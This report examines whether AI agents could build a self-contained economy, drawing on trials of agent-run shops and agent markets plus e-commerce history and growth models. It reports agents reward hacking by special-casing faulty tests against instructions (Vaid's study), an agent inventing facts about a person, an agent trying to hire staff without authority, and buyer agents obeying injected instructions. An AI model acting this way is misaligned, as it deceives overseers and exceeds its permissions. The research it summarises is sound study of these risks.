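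The trading programs can't order chips, repair a server or build a power station, so the companies that run them buy those things from ordinary suppliers. The comparison is less reassuring for agents that can hire contractors and choose suppliers, because they could gradually change what they depend on. Stopping them might also do more harm. A 15-minute halt in share trading does little damage, but a halt in a network that delivered food or electricity could do a great deal.

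### Trade among AI companies

The data-centre boom of 2026 is a different kind of control. Companies at the centre of the AI industry are paying one another huge sums, but people make the decisions. Google and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic and also own shares in it, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue. In a table of payments, this could easily look like the beginning of a closed loop.

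How closed a network of companies looks depends on which companies count as members. Epoch AI estimates that computing made up about 70% of Anthropic's spending in 2025. All of that money stayed inside the network if every AI and computing company counts as a member, but almost none of it did if only companies run by software count. A high share of trade within the AI industry is therefore a sign of a production web only if software also runs the companies.

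The boom can also move both of Kulveit and colleagues' baselines in the direction their argument predicts. Heavy investment lowers consumers' share of GDP, and rising profits at companies with few employees lower labour's share of income. Both shares can fall even while boards approve the large contracts and shareholders decide whether to keep funding them.

Critch could reply that it matters little who signs the contracts if competition leaves them no choice. The boom fits that part of his argument, since an AI company that stopped buying computing would probably fall behind. But fear of missing out also led people to overbuild railways and telephone networks, and investors eventually stopped paying. A more informative test would be whether a large AI company that cut its spending sharply kept most of its customers. If it did, its managers had more choice than Critch's argument implies.

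## What experiments with agent-run businesses and agent markets show

Company accounts rarely show which decisions software made, but experiments can, because the researchers choose which decisions to hand over. A production web would need agents that can run a company at a profit, fix their own mistakes, and make deals with other agents that both sides keep. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent-run shop might make money only because people keep fixing its mistakes, and an agent that negotiates well might still order far more stock than it can sell.

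### The main trials

The best-known trials with real shops involve Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that an agent ran in Anthropic's lunchroom with Andon Labs' help. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses of its own, a San Francisco boutique called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm.

Two other experiments put agents on both sides of a market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated markets for restaurant meals and contractors' services.

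| Trial | Models | When | Money at stake | Who bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Reported December 2025 | A quarterly sales target of $15,000 | An agent sold to staff, and a person approved its purchases |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the start | Since April 2026 | $100,000 | An agent bought stock and sold to the public |
| Stockholm café | Google Gemini | Since April 2026 | $21,000 | An agent bought supplies and sold to the public |
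| Project Deal | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | One week in December 2025 | $100 for each of 69 people | Agents on both sides |
| Magentic Marketplace | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others | October 2025 | No real money | Agents on both sides |

The two markets used models from 2025, so those models' weaknesses are poor evidence of what agents could do by the end of 2026. Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. Anthropic set up a real shop partly because a simulation leaves out many odd situations that come up in running a real one.

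### Making a profit

In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a shop.

By the end of 2025, the business was using newer models, had expanded to New York and London, and rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better tools and procedures. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

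A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they had many of the same blind spots.

Employees had also grown tired of pressing for bargains, which made them easier customers. New testers had more success. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the vending agent into giving away its entire stock.

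Andon Labs' own businesses have not made money. The café opened in mid-April with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about four weeks later it had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000. Setup costs explain some of the spending, but the café still wasn't profitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. The café took in about $200 a day in its first weeks. Ten purchases would match that only if they averaged $20, so trade has probably fallen since the opening.

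Andon Market had an unpromising start. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes empty windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Slashdot's summary of the September visit reports no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast.

These losses are weak evidence that agents can't run a business. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, and nobody opened a similar café with a human manager for comparison. With so few customers, even perfect ordering would hardly have covered a barista's wages. The cost of the language model is more informative because an ordinary café doesn't have it. According to Tuutti, it matched or exceeded the day's revenue on many days, so the café would have made no profit on those days even if its coffee, rent and staff had been free.

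### Noticing and fixing mistakes

Many of the café's mistakes came from its agent's poor memory. The agent, Mona, ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a business with a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee suggested to the Associated Press that old orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

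Memory doesn't explain all the errors. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder before it acted. A human manager might have acted sooner, or might have found out why the employee kept arriving late.

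Better records could prevent many of these failures. In Project Vend, the shop improved after changes that included showing the agent what each item had cost. A list of past orders might similarly help the café's agent.

Errors of judgement are harder to catch, because a company's records may not show them. In Project Vend, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop agent and the executive agent both supported the deal until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, the shop agent tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour. The pay was below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

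Another employee made an unsupported claim about a vote on the executive agent's name, and the shop agent eventually announced that a staff member had become the real chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control.

The agents dropped the onion contract and the guard as soon as someone objected. In a network of automated companies, the only party able to object might be the one that gains from the mistake.

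### Deals between agents

In Project Deal, agents bargained well enough to satisfy most of the people they represented. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent got $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled in the company's chat system for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Participants generally rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

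Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

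The employees hardly noticed, giving Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair. Among 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. This is a problem for the argument that owners will keep control of automated companies, because owners can't correct bad bargaining that they don't notice.

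The agents had little to do with buyers and sellers honoring their deals, since the participants were colleagues and Anthropic had promised them that the exchanges would go ahead. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one agent also made up details about the life of the employee it represented.

Bansal and colleagues set a harder task, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish at a restaurant with live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. For example, a customer whose meal costs $10 on average would gain $11 by getting the right meal for $9, but lose $7 by paying $7 for the wrong one.

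When customers' agents received the three best matches automatically, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, they made worse choices from longer lists of results. As the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

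The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

This fits Critch and Russell's claim that automated companies will come to prefer automated partners because they are faster. In this market, a restaurant whose human staff took an hour to reply would have lost nearly every sale, however good its food was. But the agents favored speed because they bought carelessly, and an owner who noticed this could tell the agent to wait for several offers.

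Dishonest sellers won extra sales from some models by using false awards and invented customer reviews. They often won every sale by disguising text as instructions to the buyer's software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but in some tests it took the first offer every time. So an agent that is hard to deceive may still be bad at comparing prices.

### What people still supplied

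Andon Labs says its shops have no human decision-makers. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, while other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. To hire a barista, the café's lead agent advertised the job, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. It also set up electricity and internet and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

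People still provided Andon Market's legal and financial basis. Its founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the agent a debit card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Andon Labs also built in protections for the workers, which limit the agent's freedom as an employer.

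How much advice the agent gets is less clear. The founders said that after the shop had its lease and money, they only observed. But Luna told Sherwood News it had a board of advisers at Andon Labs who "help with certain things". A language model's description of its own situation is weak evidence, but if the board exists, the shop is less independent than the founders suggest.

People did even more in Project Vend. They delivered goods and filled the machines. They also approved every purchase, because Anthropic didn't let the agent make payments itself, so its purchases don't count as agent-only commerce. Luna could pay without approval, but it sold to people and bought ordinary wholesale goods. All these shops had close to zero self-containment.

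Agents made the decisions for both buyers and sellers in the two markets, but neither market could have formed a closed loop. Project Deal mostly redistributed things that employees already owned. In Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents only bought and businesses' agents only sold. Bansal and colleagues say their software could also simulate supply chains in which agents do both. That would be much closer to what a production web requires.

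### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can behave differently in groups than they do alone. In Project Vend, the shop agent and the executive agent sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a more serious group behaviour, the spread of reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

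Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents could submit the correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against explicit instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer just for that test. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose behaviour depended heavily on what it could see of other agents' work.

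| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

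That gap alone doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because some problems may have been more tempting than others. But Vaid's other experiments changed only what agents saw, and the effects were also large. In teams of 7 and 256 that had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. Among agents who saw that six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, although none had seen a cheat. Agents in a market could likewise start cheating after watching honest competitors lose business.

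Warnings reduced cheating, especially early on. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents sent messages about the faulty test, compared with 30% without those messages. In a team experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.

The results show that a group of agents can come to behave in ways that few of them would alone, without any change in their training, which is one condition for Critch's story. But the agents were writing code, not trading, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The networks also used only one model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so a network with several kinds of agents might be more resistant.

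It's also uncertain how long the cheating would last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started without one. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the baseline. Cheating might therefore persist longer in companies whose agents keep detailed memories than in those whose agents start each job afresh.

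In a trading network, payment could work like the "accepted" label. If a buyer's software pays for a report with invented figures, other sellers may learn that invented figures are good enough. But the buyer loses money if it relies on the report, which gives it a reason to check more carefully next time. Nothing similar corrected the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments.

### Competition, scale and physical production

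Andon Labs' shops can lose money for as long as the company is willing to pay for them. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) criticizes Andon Market for having no clear purpose except to market the startup. If so, the publicity may be worth more to Andon Labs than the sales. Sponsorship largely protects a shop from the competition that drives Critch's story, so neither its survival nor its losses show whether agents are good managers or would lose to human ones.

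Businesses owned by people other than Andon Labs could provide better evidence. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others, according to Slashdot. An owner who pays their own rent has a strong reason to replace an agent that costs more than it earns, and to keep one that does better than a human manager.

The experimental markets also had little competition. Anthropic didn't try to make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. In Magentic Marketplace, agents didn't learn from earlier deals, so a cheated customer couldn't avoid the same seller next time. Lasting competition could make agents more careful or reward those that found the best tricks.

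Small trials can also easily miss rare failures. If one deal in 1,000 went badly wrong, a trial with 186 deals would have an 83% chance of including no such failure. A network that made a million deals a day would have about 1,000 such failures daily, and some could affect companies that had no part in the original deal.

None of the trials involved much physical production. The shops mostly resell finished goods, and the café's staff make the drinks and sandwiches. The closest thing to manufacturing in Project Vend was engraving logos on tungsten cubes, which became more profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. A self-contained network would have to build such machines itself.

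## What early e-commerce and other small markets tell us

Experiments show what agents can do at a given moment, but not how quickly trade between them might grow. The obvious precedent for that growth is online shopping, whose share of US retail rose about thirtyfold between 1999 and 2026. Other new markets looked just as promising when they were small and then disappeared, so a fair comparison has to include some of them too.

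### Online retail since 1999

The US Census Bureau published its first quarterly figure for online retail in March 2000. According to E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Releases First National Online Sales Figures*, the Bureau surveyed more than 12,000 retailers and put online sales in the last quarter of 1999 at $5.3 billion, or 0.64% of all retail sales. Even at that size, online retail mattered politically, and Nextgov's *Numbers show reality of e-sales* (2000) predicted that the figure would fuel a dispute over whether states should tax internet purchases.

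The U.S. Census Bureau counts a sale as online if the buyer places the order, or agrees on the price and terms, over the internet, by email or through a similar system. Its figures leave out travel sites and ticket agencies, according to *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). This was a large omission at first, because air travel was one of the two biggest categories of online consumer spending in 1999, according to HispanicAd's *Census* (2001). A statistic for agent trade could similarly leave out whatever agents buy most.

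The table shows when the online share of retail sales reached each doubling of its first value. It uses the rounded percentages in *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

| Online share of retail | Quarter when it was reached | Years since the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Fourth quarter of 1999 | – |
| 1.2% | Fourth quarter of 2001 | 2 |
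| 2.4% | Second quarter of 2005 | 3.5 |
| 4.8% | Second quarter of 2011 | 6 |
| 9.6% | Second quarter of 2018 | 7 |
| 19.2% | Not reached by the third quarter of 2026 | More than 8 |

The first doubling time is the least certain. A starting share anywhere between 0.55% and 0.65% would round to 0.6%, so the first doubling could have taken about 15 to 27 months. But the later slowdown is clear. Since 2015 the share has risen by about 0.9 percentage points a year, and when a share grows by the same number of points each year, each doubling takes longer than the last.

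Growth in dollars looks quite different. In 2014, online sales in FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* reached 16 times the first value in the series. They reached 32 times that value in late 2019 and 64 times in early 2024. The last doubling took just over four years, compared with five and a half for the one before, so growth seems to have sped up. This is partly because of the pandemic and partly because of inflation, since the figures aren't adjusted for prices. Anyone who tracks agent trade only in dollars could misread its growth in the same way.

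The pandemic raised the online share from 11.9% to 16.3% in one quarter of 2020, but two years later it had fallen to 14.2%. In the five years before the pandemic, the share had risen by an average of 0.92 points a year. At that rate it would have reached about 17.0% in the first quarter of 2026, close to the actual figure of 16.9%. A sudden jump in agent trade could also be growth that would have happened anyway.

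One flat year for agent trade would be weak evidence that it had reached its limit. The online share stayed at 3.6% throughout 2008, and sales fell by almost 10% between the second and fourth quarters, but growth resumed the next year.

Shoppers spent nearly 18 cents of every retail dollar online in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Some of the apparent rise since the start of the year comes from the Census Bureau's revision of the whole series in the autumn, which raised the first-quarter share, before seasonal adjustment, from 16.8% to the 17.3% now listed on FRED.

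### Electronic ordering between companies

Online retail has always been the smaller part of e-commerce. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2000* estimated that 94% of the e-commerce it measured in 2000 was between businesses. This estimate is rough because the Bureau assumed that manufacturers and wholesalers sold only to businesses, and that retailers and service companies sold only to consumers. But the difference in scale is not in doubt, since electronic orders accounted for $777 billion of manufacturers' shipments that year, compared with $29 billion of retail sales.

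Much of this trade used electronic data interchange (EDI), a way for one company's computer to send orders and invoices to another's in a standard format. American transport companies published the first common standards in 1975, before the web existed. Car plants use EDI to order parts to arrive just when they need them. In 2000, EDI carried 88% of wholesalers' electronic sales.

Electronic orders grew from 18.1% of the value of manufacturing shipments in 1999 to 67.3%, or nearly $4 trillion, in 2018, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* (2021). The share then levelled off. *How much of B2B commerce is digital?*, a review of official statistics by the software vendor Net Solutions, gives 67.6% for 2023. These totals include email and website orders and orders between plants of the same company, and the Bureau no longer publishes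 electronic data interchange (EDI) separately.

In the European Union, EDI-type orders brought in 11.2% of companies' turnover in 2022 and web orders 6.7%, according to Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024). Yet only 5.8% of companies took EDI-type orders, while 19.7% took orders through websites or apps. A small number of companies can therefore account for most of the automated trade, so a low number of participants in agent trade wouldn't prove it was unimportant.

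Electronic data interchange (EDI) is a better historical comparison for the production web than share trading or advertising auctions, because companies use it to buy inputs for physical production. Their computers have been ordering parts and materials from one another for half a century, in volumes vastly larger than x402's, and no self-contained machine economy has resulted.

EDI software doesn't normally find suppliers. Net Solutions points out that two companies using EDI for an order usually already know each other, the product and how they will set the price. Given only a need for brakes of a certain size, an agent could compare suppliers it has never dealt with and choose one. If agents take over EDI systems, the number of orders might hardly change, but the number of suppliers that software adds or drops without asking anyone would rise. That rise would be a much better sign than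 the number of orders that people were losing control of production.

The first surveys of electronic ordering also missed much of it. In March 2001 the U.S. Census Bureau put manufacturers' electronic orders for 1999 at $485 billion, or 12.0% of shipments. A year later it raised the 1999 figure to $730 billion. About half of the increase came from corrections after the Bureau contacted nearly 400 plants, some of which had reported large electronic sales in one year and none in the other. The rest came from a better method of estimating answers for plants that hadn't replied.

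Many wholesalers left out EDI sales because they didn't realise that these counted as e-commerce, even though the instructions listed them. A company that has used ordering software for years might similarly report in a survey that it has no agents, even after the software has begun choosing suppliers.

### Small markets that failed

A market's small size in its first year doesn't show whether it will grow. Amazon's sales were $511,000 in 1995 and $15.7 million in 1996. Ling and colleagues found between $0.2 million and $20.3 million of independent trade on Base over 280 days, which is much the same range. But people remember Amazon because it succeeded. If ten out of a hundred new markets eventually grow large, and all hundred are tiny in their first year, an investor can't use first-year size to pick those ten. Three failures that resemble agent trade are more useful comparisons.

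**Web micropayments.** In 1997 the web's engineers reserved status code 402 for payments, but it long went unused. Visa attributes this to the fixed fees on card payments, which made purchases under a dollar uneconomic, so websites relied on advertising instead. Fees can't be the whole explanation, because several companies built payment systems to avoid them. The best known was DigiCash, founded by the cryptographer David Chaum. Its digital money worked and attracted several large banks. Its main American trial, at Mark Twain Bank in St. Louis, signed up about 300 merchants and 5,000 customers in three years. Chaum said afterwards that merchants and customers were each unwilling to join without the other. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

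The writer Clay Shirky gave another reason in 2000, that deciding whether a web page is worth a cent takes more effort than the cent is worth. Agents weaken this objection considerably, since software can make thousands of such decisions without a person's attention. But they don't solve Chaum's problem, and x402 has it too, since most sellers in Coinbase's catalogue had earned almost nothing by June 2026.

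**Business exchanges.** Around 2000, investors expected companies to buy most of their supplies on open online markets. Chemdex sold laboratory supplies this way, and its shares passed $200 in February 2000. Ten months later its parent company decided to close it. Chemdex had to connect its system to each large customer's purchasing software, but kept only a thin margin on what it sold.

General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler announced a much larger exchange, later named Covisint, in the same month that Chemdex's shares peaked. The three companies bought about $240 billion of parts and materials a year, and Covisint soon ran auctions for billions of dollars' worth of parts. Many suppliers saw the auctions mainly as a way to force down their prices, and the carmakers kept their own purchasing systems. In 2004 the software company Compuware bought what remained of Covisint, reportedly for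 $7 million. High volume hadn't helped much, because it came from the exchange's owners and gave suppliers little reason to stay.

Meanwhile, the share of manufacturers' shipments ordered electronically kept growing, even in 2002, when the total value of shipments fell. Companies did buy from one another by computer, as investors had expected, but not on open exchanges. Machine trade could likewise become very large even if x402 fails.

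**Payments between computers.** The closest precedent is 21 Inc., a startup that had raised about $116 million by early 2015. That November it began selling a $400 computer that could buy and sell small digital services for bitcoin, using the same HTTP 402 status code that x402 uses today. The company had publicity and working software, but there was little need for computers to buy from strangers, and no software in 2015 could reliably decide what was worth buying. Rising bitcoin fees also made small payments harder, although 21 had ways to avoid paying a fee on each one.

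By 2017 the company had turned to paying people in bitcoin for answering messages. Coinbase bought it in 2018, seven years before releasing x402. Language models can now choose what to buy, and newer blockchains charge very low fees, so 21's failure is weaker evidence about x402 than it might seem. It is still unclear whether agents have enough to buy from one another.

These cases show that funding, famous partners and working technology are common among failures, so none of the three should count for much in favour of x402. The cases can't provide a success rate for new markets, because they were chosen for their resemblance to agent trade.

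### How agent trade compares with early e-commerce

When the Census Bureau first measured online retail, it was already far larger than agent trade is now. Sales of $5.3 billion in a quarter come to about $58 million a day, so one day's sales exceeded the total of x402 payments on Base over 280 days. But online shops had been in business for about five years by 1999, so Amazon's early years are a fairer match for the age of x402. Its 1999 figures are still useful for comparing the make-up of the two markets.

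| | Online retail around 1999 | Agent trade through x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent buyers | Amazon alone had 16.9 million customer accounts | 491,587 accounts paid on Base, many under shared control |
| Repeat purchases | Returning customers placed over 73% of Amazon's orders | Frequent, but the most persistent buyers were fictitious |
| Subsidy | Amazon lost $720 million on sales of $1.6 billion | Facilitators pay network fees, and some tokens rewarded payments |
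| Range of goods | Computers, books, clothing, cars and much else | Mainly data, computing, AI services and digital tokens |
| Value per transaction | Typically tens of dollars | 32 cents on average |

The most important difference between early e-commerce and agent trade is in independent buyers. Amazon added 10.7 million customer accounts in 1999, and even if some people opened two, most clearly belonged to different people. On Base, the number of paying accounts fell while payments were growing fastest. Agent trade would look much more like early e-commerce if the number of buyers with separate owners and sources of money rose steadily.

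Repeat purchases are good evidence only once the buyers are known to be independent of the seller. A reader who buys from Amazon again has spent money and probably liked the first book, but an operator can also generate repeat purchases by paying himself, which costs him almost nothing.

**Subsidy** does not clearly distinguish the two markets, since both had it. Amazon's investors covered a loss of 44 cents for every dollar of sales in 1999, and many online shops with similar losses went bankrupt soon afterwards. The important difference is whether buyers stay when the subsidy shrinks. Amazon's buyers stayed, whereas payments on Base fell sharply after Coinbase introduced its facilitator fee, though the fee may not have been the only cause.

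Early online retail wasn't very diverse either. In 2000, computer hardware made up $6 billion of online sales by internet and mail-order retailers, and books and clothing about $2 billion each. A narrow range of goods is therefore normal for a young market. The more specific concern with x402 is that almost everything on sale is digital, while a production web would also need metal, machines and electricity.

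When **transaction values** are small, a large number of payments can add up to very little money. Visa's own totals give an average x402 payment of about 14 cents, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent. The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival system from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handled about $25,000 in 115,000 payments in its first few weeks in 2026, or about 22 cents each. In the summer of 2026, the average on Base was between 5 and 6 cents. At that average, matching the online retail sales of late 1999 would take about a billion payments a day, while Base was handling about 390,000.

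### E-commerce left people in production

Online shopping changed how people bought things, but people still decided what to buy, and other people made, packed and delivered it. Even if all retail moved online tomorrow, the economy would depend on human customers and workers almost exactly as much as it does now. The growth of e-commerce can therefore help us estimate how fast a new way of buying could spread, but it is a poor guide to how fast production could stop needing people.

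A factory can automate its ordering in a few months and still need all its machinists. In 2018, two thirds of American manufacturers' shipments started with an electronic order, yet their factories still employed about 12.7 million people.

The tractor is a better precedent for removing a participant from production. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers replaced them one farm at a time because tractors were cheaper to use, and nobody had to plan the overall result. This resembles Critch's story, but the comparison fails on control, since horses never owned farms, voted or set the terms on which farmers could replace them. It still suggests that even a complete replacement in a highly competitive industry can take decades when it depends on expensive machines.

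The number of e-commerce buyers was also limited because each new customer was a person who had to get online and learn to trust a website. But one operator can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, so agent trade could grow much faster than online retail did if agents find things worth buying. Because agents are so easy to copy, a sudden rise in the number of buyers is less convincing evidence of real demand than it was in 1999.

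### The dispute over speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly its abilities improve. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting them, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. In their main historical example, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until owners redesigned the buildings and workflow around many small motors, which took about 40 years. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would include many of the power stations and chemical plants that a production web needs.

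Others answer that AI is already spreading unusually fast. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that almost 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it became widely available.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same survey to argue the opposite. Most people used AI only occasionally, so it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both readings are correct. Trying a chatbot is free and needs only a phone or computer people already own, so the number of users could rise quickly without much change in how companies worked.

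More recent figures have the same split. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, doubling roughly every three months. Online retail never grew nearly that fast after 1999. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so people experimenting at home don't account for all of the growth.

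On the other side, Net Solutions cites Census survey data in which only 17% to 20% of American companies, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees, used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. These figures count any use, so the share that lets software make purchases must be smaller. Low adoption can still be consistent with fast revenue growth if a minority of companies are using far more AI than before. A production web could grow out of such a minority, and a survey that counts every company equally would be slow to show it.

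Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for existing companies, which have habits, contracts and staff to reorganise. A new company can build its work around agents from the first day, just as Amazon could start online without converting a chain of bookshops. Critch's story depends on competition from such companies. But new companies also need permits, bank accounts and suppliers. Andon Labs' agent could run a shop only after people had signed the lease. Even with competitors like Amazon, more than four fifths of American retail was still offline in 2026.

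The pandemic showed that institutions can move much faster when they have to. Online retail gained more than four points of market share in three months, about as much as in the previous five years, because websites, warehouses and delivery networks already existed. In a similar shock in 1999, most shops could not have sold online at all. A slow rise in the use of agents is therefore only partly reassuring. If companies gradually connect their purchasing systems to agents but keep people in charge of approvals, a recession or a price war could lead many of them to drop the approvals within months, though they could not build automated mines and chip plants that quickly.

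## What can be inferred from the early part of an S-curve

New technologies often spread along an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. If agent trade is following such a curve, the payment records cover little more than a year at the very bottom of it. At best, they show how fast trade is growing, and they give almost no information about how high the ceiling will be.

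### The logistic curve

The simplest formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in 1838 to describe population growth. If *s* is the share of trade that agents carry out at time *t*, then

*s* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the midpoint (the time when the share reaches half the ceiling), and *r* is the growth rate at the start, before the ceiling has any noticeable effect. The growth rate later is *r*(1 − *s*/*K*), which is 90% of *r* when the share is a tenth of the ceiling and half of *r* at the midpoint.

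Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves

*s* ≈ (*K*e^(−*rm*)) × e^(*rt*)

which is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/*r*. An analyst can estimate *r* from early data, and also the value of the bracket. But the bracket combines the ceiling and the midpoint, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits as well as a low ceiling with an early one.

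Suppose agents handle about 0.1% of trade between companies, and their share has been doubling every six months. The table compares a curve that levels off at 1% of trade with one that levels off at 50%.

| Time | Share if the ceiling is 1% | Share if the ceiling is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 0.0062% | 0.0062% |
| One year ago | 0.024% | 0.025% |
| Now | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| In one year | 0.29% | 0.40% |
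| In two years | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| In three years | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| In five years | 1.0% | 34% |

The two shares differ by about a tenth now and by a factor of 34 in five years. An analyst would find the curves even harder to tell apart than the current gap suggests, because the growth rate is also unknown. If the higher curve has a doubling time of 6.2 months instead of 6, it can stay within 3% of the lower one throughout the past two years.

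A count that misses half the trade every month still has the right shape, so a constant error like this matters little. Errors that change from month to month are much worse, and they are common in agent-payment data. On 9 June 2026, according to Ling and colleagues, one buyer began paying one seller on Base, and daily payments rose by about 395,000, compared with an average of about 145,500 a day for the first half of the year. Changes this large make it impossible to detect a 10% difference between two curves.

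### The Bass model and errors in early fits

The logistic equation doesn't explain why anyone adopts something new. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass proposed a model with two reasons, outside influence (such as advertising) and imitation of earlier adopters. If *F* is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

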